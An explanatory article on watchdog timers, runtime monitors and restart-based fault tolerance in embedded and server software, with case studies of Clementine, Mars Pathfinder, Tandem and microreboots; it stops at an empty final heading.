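# Watchdog timers and runtime monitors as a cheaper substitute for fully correct software, and their limits

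## What are watchdogs and runtime monitors, and what do they replace?

A watchdog timer is a countdown timer that resets a computer unless the software restarts the countdown before it runs out. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a running system against stated requirements and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system violates one. Engineers use both because they can rarely show that a program is free of mistakes. Many microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside washing machines and cars, have a built-in watchdog. Space probes carry watchdogs because nobody can reach them to reset their computers by hand.

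Both devices stand in for something more ambitious, namely software that is right in the first place.

### What "fully correct" means

A specification is the written statement of what a program must do. A program is fully correct when it meets its specification for every possible input. Establishing this requires a mathematical proof, which a computer now usually checks step by step. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may access). Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its code always follows its specification. Gerwin Klein has described the result as a precise prediction of how the kernel behaves in all situations and for all inputs.

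Testing cannot show that a program is fully correct, mostly because there are too many cases to try. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave an example in the lecture *On the reliability of programs*. Dijkstra's university had a computer that multiplied 27-bit numbers, which allowed 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. Testing that single instruction on all of them, at 2¹⁴ per second, would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. If a program has N components and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole program is right with probability pᴺ. For a thousand components at 99.9 percent each, that is about 37 percent.

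Very small problems are an exception. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that running a function on every one of a finite set of inputs in effect proves it correct, but few programs that matter are small enough to test this way.

One could accept a low failure rate instead of requiring certainty. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected time to the first failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

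Proof does something that testing can't, but it only shows that a program matches its specification. The seL4 team warns on its page about the kernel, Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports that AI coding agents wrote a version of SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. A proof tool confirmed all 1,190 required properties, which mostly ruled out crashes such as number overflows. But the agents had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The opening handshake with a standard SSH program appeared to work, then the first encrypted packet decrypted wrongly. The proofs missed the error because nobody had written the key formula down as a property to prove.

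A proof also depends on assumptions about everything underneath the program. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. The team later extended the proof to the binary code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, but the seL4 project says other assumptions remain.

Proofs have taken a lot of work. Verified software is still the exception, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), because people have had to write the proofs by hand. AI is now reducing the need for that manual work.

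### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between "bug", "error" and "failure", which most people use more or less interchangeably. The distinction matters here because a monitor is meant to stop one from leading to the next.

A heating thermostat whose programmer forgot about the spring clock change has a fault, which is a defect in the code. The fault lies dormant all winter. On the night the clocks go forward, the time stored in the thermostat becomes an hour slow, and this wrong internal state is the error. On Monday morning the heating comes on an hour late and the household gets up in the cold. This wrong behaviour, visible from outside, is the failure.

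These definitions follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which adds that many errors never turn into failures. If the owner has set the same temperature for the whole day, the heating works correctly even though the stored time is wrong. The paper also points out that the chain repeats at each level of a system. The thermostat's failure is a fault in the heating system that contains it, and if something else in that system compensates, the house stays warm. A watchdog or monitor exploits this by leaving the fault in place and trying to stop its consequences before they harm anyone.

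(One awkward case: a system can follow its specification to the letter and still fail, if the specification did not describe what its users needed. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a fault in the specification. A monitor that checks the same specification will not help with it.)

How a device should respond to a detected fault depends on whether it has a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm. For an electric kettle, the safe state is "off".

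A fail-silent system stops its output when it detects a fault. For example, a kitchen scale may blank its display when its sensor gives nonsense readings, so the cook doesn't rely on a wrong measurement. This is acceptable because the cook can manage without the scale. A car's brakes must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, because the driver can't safely do without them. Cars therefore have two separate hydraulic circuits, so that if one leaks, the other still works. Fail-operational systems cost more because they need redundant components.

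### What a watchdog checks and what a monitor checks

A watchdog receives one signal from the program, called a kick, which restarts a countdown. If the kicks stop for long enough, typically between ten milliseconds and a minute, the watchdog resets the computer. In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* explains that a basic watchdog therefore detects only a complete hang. It cannot detect whether individual tasks are running on schedule, let alone working correctly.

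Suppose the program in a microwave oven gets stuck while the oven is heating. The kicks stop, the countdown runs out, and the reset switches the heating off. Now suppose the program runs without getting stuck but contains a wrong comparison, so the oven keeps heating after someone opens the door. The kicks still arrive on time, so the watchdog does nothing, as its designers intended.

A runtime monitor for the same oven needs one input from the door switch, one from the heating circuit, and the rule that the heating must never be on while the door is open. When the oven breaks the rule, the monitor cuts the power, whether the program has hung, has a wrong comparison in it, or has a defect that nobody has thought of. But somebody has to think of the rule first. Unlike a watchdog, which needs hardly any description of what the program is for, a monitor needs at least part of the specification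 in a form that a machine can check.

Some more elaborate watchdogs require the program to return the right answer to a small calculation at the right moment. This is evidence that the code is running in the right order, but not evidence about the door.

Computer scientists call the study of such monitors runtime verification. According to Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a monitor observes an execution step by step and reaches a verdict from the part observed so far. The verdict may be that the system has violated the requirement, that it is now certain to satisfy it, or that the outcome is still undecided. For the oven, the outcome stays undecided as long as nothing goes wrong, because somebody may open the door in the next second. Engineers can write a monitor by hand or generate it from the formal statement of the requirement. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent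 Systems* (2025), the generated monitor is typically an automaton, a small machine that moves from state to state as events come in.

Dijkstra observed that the multiplier in his example would perform only a negligible fraction of its 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications in its working life. A proof has to cover all of them because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up, whereas a monitor checks only the ones that do, as they happen.

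Casting out nines is an old way to check school arithmetic. To check that 347 × 29 = 10,063, a pupil adds up the digits of each number until a single digit remains, which gives 5, 2 and 1. Then 5 × 2 is 10, which reduces to 1, so the two sides agree. The check takes a few seconds and does not depend on how the pupil did the multiplication. It would catch the mistake if the pupil had written 10,073, but not if the pupil had swapped two digits and written 10,603. Engineers call an error that a check fails to catch a missed detection, and an alarm when nothing is wrong a false alarm. Simple checks usually produce some missed detections or some false alarms.

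### The bargain, and the engineers who dislike it

Developers who use a watchdog or runtime monitor accept that the large program has bugs and will go on having them. They concentrate their care on a small part that limits what those bugs can do. Avižienis and colleagues would call this choosing fault tolerance (avoiding failures although faults are present) over fault prevention (keeping the faults out). The computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) called a version of it "using simplicity to control complexity". In the simplest designs, the small part only switches things off or restarts them. In more ambitious ones, it brings in a simple backup controller.

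A monitor replaces the proof of one requirement or a few, so it guarantees less than a proof of the whole program would. The oven's monitor guarantees something about the door, but the oven may still fail to heat food all the way through. Engineers naturally pick the requirements whose violation would hurt somebody.

Ganssle's *A Designer's Guide to Watchdog Timers* describes a long-running dispute among people who build embedded systems (computers inside other products). More than a few of them consider watchdogs unnecessary and advise writing software that does not crash. Dijkstra's lecture is probably the best case for that side. It argues that programmers should build only programs they can fully understand, and should look for the habits that produce bugs and drop them. On this view, programmers who no longer understand a program will never make it reliable, and adding a watchdog will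 not restore their understanding.

Ganssle sympathises with the aim but doubts that many products will achieve it. He calculates that a million-line program that is 99.99 percent correct still has 100 bugs, and few organisations get anywhere near that level. Counting one bug per wrong line is crude, but a better count would hardly strengthen the case for relying on perfect software. Writing about testing, the programmer Ron Jeffries similarly argues that no technique, including proof, gives complete certainty, and that each reduces errors but takes some effort.

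Ganssle's other argument seems stronger because it concerns a problem that better programming does not remove. Particles from space strike memory chips and flip bits. IBM found in the 1990s that a typical computer had about one such error a month for every 256 megabytes of memory. That figure is old, but particles still flip bits, so perfect code on perfectly built hardware can still crash. A proof that assumes working hardware does not cover such a crash, but a watchdog can at least restart the machine afterwards.

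Much of the case for writing correct software still holds. Ganssle concedes that even the best watchdog circuit is a poor safety mechanism when the code around it is badly constructed. A basic watchdog also misses a program that produces wrong results but resets the timer on schedule. And writing correct software is more practical than it was two years ago. Donaldson spent years trying to make proof work on large programs, then largely gave it up for testing. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Donaldson reports that the AI models of late 2025 brought a step change in writing proofs, and now expects that projects which used to take heroic effort may become mainstream. Donaldson also warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, so making proofs easier to write does not solve the problem of the swapped fields in Philipp's SSH program.

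The two sides are to some extent talking about different faults. Care and proof deal with defects in the code, for whatever the specification covers. Watchdogs and monitors deal with whatever is left over, including the stray particle, but only when circumstances allow. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The fault is detectable, through some sign that the watchdog or monitor can pick up.
2. The monitor does not share the fault.
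3. There is time to act before the harm is done.
4. There is a safe action to take.

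## How does a watchdog timer work, and what makes one hard to fool?

A watchdog timer is little more than a counter. A clock signal lowers the count by one at every tick, and a kick restores it. A missing kick is the sign of a fault, so if the count reaches zero before one arrives, the timer sends a signal down the processor's reset line, and the processor restarts as if someone had switched it off and on.

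The size of the counter and the speed of the clock determine the timeout, which is the longest gap between kicks that the timer allows. The lecture slides *Run-Time Methods for Making Embedded Systems Robust* calculate it for one microcontroller. Its clock ticks 2.5 million times a second, a divider passes on one tick in 128, and the counter takes 32,768 steps to reach zero. The timeout is 32,768 × 128 ÷ 2,500,000, or about 1.7 seconds. Analog Devices' *Watchdogs Improve System Reliability* gives a timeout range of 100 milliseconds to 2 seconds for standard watchdog chips.

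In the microwave oven whose program got stuck, the reset switches the heating off. The program then sets up its memory and devices and enters its main loop, which it repeats for as long as the oven is on, kicking the watchdog in every round. Many chips keep a flag through the reset, so the program can tell whether somebody has just plugged the oven in or the watchdog has fired.

The kick belongs at the end of the loop. A kick at the start shows only that the loop began, as Koopman explains in *How Long Should You Set Your Watchdog Timer* (2015), so a program that abandoned every pass halfway through would keep kicking the watchdog. Kicking from a timer interrupt is even worse. A timer interrupt is a short routine that the hardware runs at fixed intervals, whatever the main program is doing, so it can keep kicking after everything else has hung. Koopman's *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014)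 lists this as bad practice. The mistake is easy to make, and the sample program in the lecture slides kicks the watchdog from such an interrupt.

### Stopping a crashed program from kicking

A watchdog easily catches a program that hangs in one place, but Ganssle points out in *Watchdogs Redux* (2011) that crashed programs rarely stop. They usually jump to an arbitrary address and execute whatever instructions are there, which may happen to include a kick that restarts the timer.

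Many processors therefore accept a kick only when the program writes two particular numbers in sequence, so a single stray write can't restart the countdown. Motorola's 68332 requires 55 and then AA, in base 16. Ganssle approves of the idea in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, but points out that programs often use the same two numbers to test memory. The 68332's watchdog has an address just as a memory cell does, so a memory test that ran past the end of the memory could keep restarting the countdown.

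Two-value kicks don't help if the program has fallen into a short loop that contains the genuine kick. A windowed watchdog does, because it also resets the processor when a kick comes too early. To set the window, engineers need to know how much the timing of a healthy program varies. Koopman takes a loop that starts every 100 ms and needs between 40 and 75 ms to finish:

- The shortest gap between kicks comes when a slow round precedes a fast one. The program waits 25 ms for the next start and then runs for 40 ms, which makes 65 ms.
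- The longest gap comes when a fast round precedes a slow one, and is 60 + 75 = 135 ms.

The window can therefore run from 65 to 135 ms. If the operating system may start the loop at any point within its 100 ms slot, the window has to widen to between 40 and 160 ms, and the watchdog will miss more faults. Some windowed watchdogs, according to In Compliance Magazine, count early and late kicks and reset the processor only when the count gets too high, so one slow pass through the loop does not restart the machine.

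A program can also signal the watchdog on time while skipping part of its work. Question-and-answer watchdogs are designed to catch this by requiring the program to send the answer to a small calculation, which they accept only within the window. The simplest version that In Compliance Magazine describes uses four questions in a fixed order. The answers will be wrong if the program runs its parts in the wrong order or the processor makes arithmetic errors. Other versions draw the questions from a pseudo-random sequence, which catches a program stuck repeating an old answer. Engineers mostly use these watchdogs where the safety standards for cars and industrial machinery are strictest.

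Engineers who have only a simple watchdog can get some of the same protection in software. Ganssle proposes a variable that records how far the program has got. The program sets it to 5555 at the start of the main loop. A first checking routine adds 1111 and confirms that the result is 6666. Near the end of the loop the program adds 2222, and a second routine confirms that the variable now holds 8888, sets it to zero and kicks the watchdog. If any check fails, the program halts so that the countdown runs out. A runaway program that keeps calling the second routine fails the check, because the variable no longer holds 8888.

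Ganssle himself points out a gap in this scheme. A crashed program might jump into the middle of the second routine, past the check and just before the kick. He therefore makes the routine check the variable again and halt if the program got in this way. But the kick may already have gone out, giving the crashed program another full timeout before the reset. The second check also relies on a crashed computer to do a comparison correctly.

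*Watchdogs Redux* describes a research design by Shankar and Lysecky that needs no kicks. Extra circuitry tracks the addresses from which the processor fetches instructions, using a debugging output that many chips already have. It compares them with a profile recorded during development and intervenes when the program goes to an unexpected address. The circuitry took up about 3 percent of the processor's silicon area. Developers have to record a new profile whenever they rebuild the program, because the addresses shift.

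None of this detects a program that runs the right instructions in the right order and on time, but on corrupted data. Ganssle retells a story about a kitchen extractor fan. Its lights flashed and all three speed buttons gave full speed until the owner restarted it at the breaker panel. The fan was clearly still running a program of some sort. Ganssle doesn't know whether it had a watchdog, and suspects that a conventional one might not have helped.

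### Keeping the watchdog out of the program's reach

A runaway program may switch the watchdog off instead of kicking it. Texas Instruments' MSP430 lets software do this at any time, as long as the instruction includes the value 5A as a kind of password. Ganssle doubts that this is enough protection, because 5A also stands for an addition instruction and therefore appears in ordinary program code.

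A better defence is a write-once setting. The program configures the watchdog at start-up, and the hardware ignores every later attempt to change it. Motorola's MCF5204 has such settings, but it still lets software change the address at which the processor begins after a reset. A runaway program could overwrite that address, and the watchdog would then restart the processor in the wrong place. Ganssle concludes that software should be unable to alter the watchdog or anything the watchdog needs.

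Most built-in watchdogs count the ticks of the processor's own clock. If a bad solder joint stops that clock, the processor and the countdown both stop, so the watchdog never triggers a reset. A watchdog with a separate clock keeps counting and still triggers one.

Putting the watchdog on a separate chip gives more protection, because a fault on a chip is very hard to confine to one part of it, according to a reply to readers of *Effective Use of External Watchdog* (2010). Ganssle would use a second, very simple processor costing about fifty cents, and use built-in watchdogs only in products that are harmless or have to be extremely cheap. The two chips also need separate power supplies, because a single voltage disturbance can upset both chips if they share one, according to In Compliance Magazine.

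The reset should also include the peripherals, the surrounding chips that run motors, displays and sensors. A runaway program may have sent them arbitrary commands, and restarting only the processor leaves them in whatever state those commands produced. Electrical noise can cause a similar problem even without a bug, by making a sensor chip miscount the pulses on the line it shares with the processor. The two then fall out of step and the line freezes.

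Sometimes even a complete reset is not enough. Ganssle was present when a gauge that measured the thickness of hot steel with gamma rays failed. Defective hardware crashed the gauge's program, and the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed program was still executing instructions, and it caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while the company's vice-president for engineering had his head in the beam.

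The gauge reached its safe state and then left it. Restarting the program would not have repaired the hardware, so the shutter needed to stay closed until somebody had checked the machine. A designer of safety equipment, commenting on *Proper Watchdog Timer Use*, describes a common arrangement for this, in which the external watchdog switches every safety-related output to its safe state and a latch holds it there so that the program cannot resume by itself.

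Resets also destroy evidence. One company heard complaints that its product was getting slower over the years. Ganssle's team found that an unconnected input was crashing the program up to several thousand times a second, and that the watchdog was restarting it so quickly that customers noticed only the delay. A light that flashed at each reset would have revealed the problem during development. (Koopman thinks that engineers should track down the cause of every watchdog reset they see in testing, because a sound system should never produce one.)

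Some watchdogs therefore act in two stages. When the countdown ends, the timer first triggers an interrupt so the program can save a record of what it was doing, then resets the processor shortly afterwards. *In Compliance Magazine* gives 100 ms and 500 ms as example settings for the two stages. The interrupt must not replace the reset, because handling it depends on the processor that has just gone wrong. On some Motorola processors, a crash can corrupt the register that tells the processor where to store its working data. An interrupt then causes a second fault, and only a reset will restart the processor.

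The watchdog itself may be broken, and nobody would notice until it was needed. Technicians often disable it for testing by removing a jumper, a small connector, and may forget to put it back. Murphy, in *Watchdog Timers* (2000), suggests testing the watchdog at every start-up. The program deliberately stops kicking the watchdog, lets it reset the processor, and then checks that the reset came at the right time.

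### A check-in for many tasks

Larger embedded systems run several tasks at once, such as reading sensors, driving a motor and updating a display. Each task can crash while the others keep running. If only the display task kicks the watchdog, the motor task can stay crashed for hours without the watchdog resetting the system.

A kick from the lowest-priority task does not show that all the more urgent tasks have had their turn. Koopman explains that when an urgent task crashes, it stops using the processor, so the lowest-priority task gets more time and kicks the watchdog more reliably.

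The remedy is to send the kick only if every task has reported since the last one:

```
each task, when it finishes a round of its work:
    reported[this task] = yes

watchdog task, at short regular intervals:
    if reported[t] = yes for every task t:
        set reported[t] = no for every task t
        kick the watchdog
    otherwise:
        do not kick
```

If one task dies, its entry stays at "no", the kicks stop, and the hardware resets the system. The tasks don't measure time themselves, which Koopman counts as an advantage because a defective task could measure it incorrectly.

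A task that waits for outside events, such as key presses, may be idle all night, and the watchdog should not reset the machine for that. Murphy dealt with this on a medical ventilator by adding a third value, "asleep", which the watchdog task accepts as healthy. A task sets its entry to "asleep" just before it starts waiting and to "alive" just after. However, the watchdog then misses tasks that are stuck waiting for each other. If three tasks are each waiting for the next one in a circle, all three stay "asleep" forever and the kicks continue. Murphy recommends drawing a diagram of which task waits for which and looking for circles. Where a circle is unavoidable, a separate and much longer time limit on one of the waits will break it.

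Yes-or-no reports also miss a task that runs far too often. Ganssle has each task add one to a counter every time it runs. The watchdog task checks the counters, say once a second, and kicks the watchdog only if each count is between a minimum and a maximum. A task that starts every 50 ms should have a count of about 20. For less regular tasks, developers can run the product's full test suite for a day or a week, record the highest and lowest counts, and add a margin. A task that runs only once an hour needs a separate rule or must go unwatched.

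Koopman says that the watchdog task commonly runs at low priority, but Murphy prefers to give it a higher priority than every task it monitors so that it can record which one failed to report. However, a high-priority watchdog may take the processor when another task has a deadline to meet.

### How long the timeout can be

A watchdog has to restore correct output before the fault causes harm, and the timeout is only part of the delay. Suppose a machine can tolerate wrong output for 100 ms. In the worst case, the program hangs immediately after a kick, so the wrong output lasts for the whole timeout. The processor then has to reset, start the program and produce its first correct output. If the timeout is 40 ms and these steps take 50 ms, the total is 90 ms, which leaves 10 ms to spare.

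If an update adds self-tests at start-up and the restart takes 80 ms instead of 50, the total becomes 120 ms and the watchdog comes too late, even though its settings haven't changed. Shortening the timeout may not help. If the healthy program sometimes goes 30 ms between kicks, any timeout below 30 ms will reset a healthy machine.

| Timeout | Reset and restart | Longest wrong output | Result with a 100 ms limit |
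|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 50 ms | 90 ms | 10 ms to spare |
| 40 ms | 80 ms | 120 ms | 20 ms too late |
| 15 ms | 80 ms | 95 ms | 5 ms to spare, but false alarms in normal running |

The timeout must be longer than the longest healthy gap between kicks and shorter than the tolerated time minus the restart time. In the second and third rows of the table, it would have to be more than 30 ms and less than 20 ms, so no timeout works. The engineers would have to speed up the restart or find some other protection.

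The check-in scheme can also delay the reset by up to one normal interval between kicks, because if a task dies right after reporting, its report still counts towards the next kick. If kicks normally come every 10 ms, this delay can use up the whole 10 ms of margin in the first row.

Koopman does the same calculation for an appliance that can go without its controls for 500 ms. The restart takes up to 120 ms, so the timeout can be at most 380 ms. His rule of thumb for the minimum is twice the loop period, which is 200 ms here. Any timeout between these limits will do, and engineers can choose one without studying the program's timing in detail. Koopman doesn't recommend this shortcut for safety-critical systems. It is mainly for teams that would otherwise choose the longest available timeout, or turn the watchdog off, because they don't know what else to do.

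How much the restart matters depends on the machine. If the reset immediately turns a heater off, and "off" is safe, the danger ends when the watchdog times out, and a slow restart is only an inconvenience. A patient on a ventilator, however, needs air during the restart too. Murphy suggests that a timeout of 500 ms might suit a ventilator that can recover within a second, whereas ten seconds would be far too long. On the Space Shuttle's main engine controller, the watchdog handed control to a backup computer instead of waiting for a restart. Its timeout was 18 ms, less than one major control cycle, so the backup took over before the engine could do anything irreversible.

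A watchdog cannot prevent damage that happens before its countdown ends. Murphy notes that a runaway loop can fill a memory chip with meaningless data long before then, so stored data needs separate protection such as a checksum.

If the timeout is too short, the watchdog can also fire before the program has initialised and sent its first kick, so the machine restarts over and over. Some watchdogs allow a longer first timeout to prevent this. Otherwise, Koopman advises placing a few kicks between the stages of initialisation, but never inside a loop, because a program stuck in that loop would keep kicking the watchdog.

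### Clementine

The American spacecraft Clementine spent two months mapping the Moon in 1994 and then set off for the asteroid Geographos. One of its computers could fire the thrusters, although ground controllers normally did so. To keep a thruster from staying on too long, the designers had included a software time limit that ran on the same computer.

On 7 May the program ran into a kind of arithmetic error that it had handled about 3,000 times before. In Ganssle's account, the data reaching Earth varied wildly and then froze. Controllers sent software reset commands for 20 minutes, but none worked. A hardware reset finally did. By then the thrusters had burned nearly all the fuel and the spacecraft was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute, so the visit to the asteroid was cancelled.

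The time limit had failed because it needed the hung processor to enforce it. The processor also had a built-in hardware watchdog, but the project had decided not to use it, over the objections of the lead software designer. (The software of the Mars Pathfinder probe also hung, but its watchdog was working.)

A shortage of time and money seems to have played a large part. Clementine's builders had less than two years and launched it before they had written and tested all of its software, according to the Space Studies Board's *Mission Implementation*. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a loss that matches Clementine's. The project lacked the resources to build the independent watchdog it had planned, and an upload to the spacecraft had left out a correction to a defective countdown timer.

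Ganssle may be too confident in writing that the mission was lost for lack of a few lines of watchdog code. He also reports that the software team wished they had used the watchdog, but thought a normal, simple one might not have been robust enough to catch this failure. He does not give their reasons, but the wild data suggest that the processor kept executing something for a while after the error, and a program in that condition can kick the watchdog by accident. A windowed or question-and-answer watchdog would have had a better chance. Resets evidently worked, since hardware resets from the ground had already revived the computer about 16 times, but Clementine lacked anything on board to trigger one within seconds.

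Engineers on the next asteroid mission, NEAR, learned to put such a time limit in hard-wired circuitry. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Learning from Other People's Mistakes* (2007), NEAR later had a similar computer crash, during which its thrusters fired thousands of times. The hard-wired timer cut off each firing immediately, and the spacecraft survived. The official inquiry, *The NEAR Rendezvous*, could not explain why the spacecraft's automatic fault protection had failed to correct the problem quickly, and its simulations never reproduced the full sequence of events.

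## Why does restarting a faulty program so often work?

When a watchdog resets a computer, the program loses the contents of its working memory and starts from the beginning. This removes the error (the wrong internal state) but leaves the fault in the code. Even so, the program usually doesn't go wrong again immediately, as anyone who has switched a router off and on knows.

Restarting often works because many faults cause trouble only in particular circumstances. Suppose a ticket machine crashes if a passenger presses "cancel" during the two milliseconds in which it is reading a card. When the passenger tries again after the restart, they will almost certainly not press "cancel" during the read.

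### Bugs that vanish on a second try

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, distinguished repeatable bugs, which occur on every try, from transient bugs, which go away when the program tries again. Gray called them Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs, after the physicists Bohr and Heisenberg.

A repeatable bug depends only on what the user asks the program to do, whereas a transient bug also depends on timing or on conditions that build up as the program runs. For example, two tasks may update the same number at the same moment, or a counter may overflow after weeks of use. Gray conjectured that most bugs in mature software are transient, because programmers can reproduce the repeatable ones and so find and fix them before release.

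Gray worked at Tandem, which made computers for customers who needed them to keep running. Tandem ran important programs as pairs of processes. Each process checked its own data and stopped if it found an error. Its partner then took over and retried the operation. Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems for one such program, the spooler, which queues documents for printing. Only one of 132 software faults recurred on the retry.

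A partner process helps because it runs slightly later than the original, in slightly different circumstances. Two processors that execute the same instructions in step protect against broken hardware, but both hit a programming bug at the same moment.

The spooler was only one program, and Gray regretted having no better numbers, but Tandem's overall record fits the conjecture. The company supplied about 4 million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines remained, or about 4,000 in all. Yet customers with more than 2,000 systems reported only 166 system failures in seven months. Excluding the early troubles of new products and failures of unduplicated disks, software caused a quarter of the remaining 107 failures, and mistakes in running and maintaining the systems caused 42 percent.

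### What a faster restart is worth

Availability is the fraction of time during which a system works:

availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

Gray described a typical large computer of the time that failed every two weeks and took 90 minutes to return to normal. Reconnecting the terminals could take most of that time. The table shows the effect of making repairs ten times faster or crashes ten times rarer.

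| | Time to failure | Time to repair | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 336 hours | 90 minutes | 99.56% | 39 hours |
| Repair ten times faster | 336 hours | 9 minutes | 99.96% | 3.9 hours |
| Crashes ten times rarer | 3,360 hours | 90 minutes | 99.96% | 3.9 hours |

Availability depends only on the ratio of time to failure to repair time, so halving the repair time improves it as much as doubling the time to failure. In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) argue that faster repair is often the better goal, because engineers can measure repair time directly, whereas measuring a very long time to failure takes many years of operation. They also cite evidence that users find a website with short, frequent outages more available than one with long, rare outages, even when the total downtime is equal.

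However, the formula measures only time. The system with faster repair still crashes about 26 times a year, compared with fewer than three for the system with rarer crashes. If every crash ruins a batch of chemicals, preventing crashes is worth much more than repairing them faster. Availability is also the wrong measure for a system that cannot pause at all.

### Planned restarts and partial restarts

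Some programs get worse the longer they run. A program with a memory leak, for example, keeps taking memory without releasing it, and eventually none is left. Engineers call this software ageing, and they can restart the program at a quiet time before it crashes. Candea and colleagues report that large web portals routinely restarted their server processes because of known leaks, and that a major search engine rebooted all its machines in turn.

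A restart can lose important data that a program keeps only in working memory. Crash-only software avoids this by keeping that data in a separate store, such as a database. It consists of small components that do not rely on each other's internal state, and a component that gets no response from another within a time limit resends its request. Operators can therefore safely stop any part of the software without warning.

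This design allows a single component to be restarted, which its inventors call a microreboot. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested it on an auction website modelled on eBay, with 500 simulated customers. Restarting one component usually took between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, while restarting the whole server program took 19 seconds. They then introduced three different faults, ten minutes apart. Full restarts led to an average of 3,917 failed requests per fault, compared with 78 for microreboots. Much of the difference came from customers who were using other parts of the site and were not interrupted.

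A quick restart also limits the harm from a false alarm, so the recovery program on the auction site could restart a component on weak evidence of a fault. If that did not help, it restarted larger and larger parts of the system, up to the operating system, and finally called a human.

These results probably slightly overstate how well microreboots work. The researchers found no systematic studies of the faults in such systems, so they chose which faults to introduce based on advice from people in the industry. They also introduced many of the faults only once, for example by overwriting a table in memory. A real bug that overwrites the table may do so again after the restart.

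The programming language Erlang, which Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, makes partial restarts a routine part of programming. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory. Processes called supervisors start the others and restart any that crash. The programmer chooses whether a supervisor restarts only the crashed process or also the ones that work with it, and sets a limit on restarts, such as three in ten seconds. If crashes exceed that limit, the supervisor shuts down all the processes it manages and itself, and the supervisor above it handles the failure.

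### Mars Pathfinder

The Pathfinder probe landed on Mars on 4 July 1997, carrying a small rover and a weather station. About a week later, its computer began to reset itself. NASA left the rover idle for a day so that engineers could investigate (Mishkin, mission log, 1997). One reset interrupted the transmission of a panorama. The Spokesman-Review's *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break* reported that a spokesperson compared the computer to a PC given too many things to do at once.

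The best-known explanation, *What really happened on Mars?* (Jones, 1997), retells a conference talk. Glenn Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, replied with a correction, and this account follows his version.

On Pathfinder's computer, more urgent tasks could interrupt less urgent ones. Eight times a second, a distribution task passed on new data from the instruments, and then an even more urgent scheduling task prepared the next round. The scheduling task first checked that the distribution task had finished, and triggered a reset if it had not. This check acted as a watchdog in software.

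The weather task was among the least urgent. It shared a lock with the distribution task, and only one task could hold the lock at a time. The resets happened like this:

1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Tasks of medium urgency interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the lock to pass on weather data, so it had to wait.
4. The medium tasks kept running, which prevented the weather task from releasing the lock.
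5. The scheduling task found that the distribution task had not finished, and reset the computer.

Engineers call this priority inversion, because tasks of medium urgency hold up a more urgent one.

Each reset restarted all the hardware and software and cancelled the day's remaining commands, so that work had to wait until the next day. Contrary to Jones's version, the data already in memory survived. The program then ran normally, as one would expect with a transient bug, until the same unlucky sequence occurred again. The spokesperson's comparison was partly right, since the sequence was likely only when the computer was busy. The radio link was better than the team had expected, so Pathfinder was handling more data than in any test. According to *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997), engineers had tested all the tasks at high rates, but not all at once.

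To find the cause, the team repeatedly ran the same activities on a copy of the system on Earth, with software that recorded what each task was doing. The reset occurred within 18 hours, and the recording made the cause obvious. The team fixed it with a setting called priority inheritance, which temporarily makes a task that holds a lock as urgent as the most urgent task waiting for it, so medium-priority tasks can no longer interrupt it. The operating system's manufacturer had left this setting off to save time.

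Switching the setting on affected every lock of the same type, so the team and the manufacturer first checked for side effects. The team then sent Pathfinder the differences between the old and new software, and a program on board checked and installed them. The spacecraft carried two copies of its software. *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Woehr, 1999) explains that the engineers always left one original copy unchanged so that they had a clean version to start from.

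The team had seen the problem before the landing but could not reproduce it. With little time left, they concentrated on the landing software. Reeves defends this choice on the grounds that they knew the spacecraft would reset and recover. That seems reasonable for work on the surface, where a reset lost at most the rest of a day. But the resets only gave the team more time, and they continued until the team repaired the code.

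### When the damage is already on the disk

A restart clears working memory but not disks or databases. If the program saved wrong data before it crashed, it will read the same wrong data when it starts again.

As a precaution, programs can check their data constantly and stop at the first inconsistency, as Tandem's did, so that an error has less time to spread. They can also use transactions, which are groups of changes that a database carries out either completely or not at all. If a bank's program takes €100 from one account and crashes before adding it to another, the database puts the €100 back. But if the program miscalculates the amount as €1,000 and completes the transfer, the database stores the wrong amount. In the auction experiment, some faults of this type, such as swapping two users' identification numbers, left wrong data in the database. A restart got the website working again,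 but somebody had to correct the data by hand.

Many recovery systems regularly save a program's entire state so that the program can resume from the latest copy after a crash. Saving more often reduces the work lost but makes it more likely that the latest copy already contains the error. In *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*, Chandra and Chen (2002) measured how often this happens. Recovery worked well for operating system faults but poorly for application faults, because the saved state often included the corruption.

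### Bugs that come back

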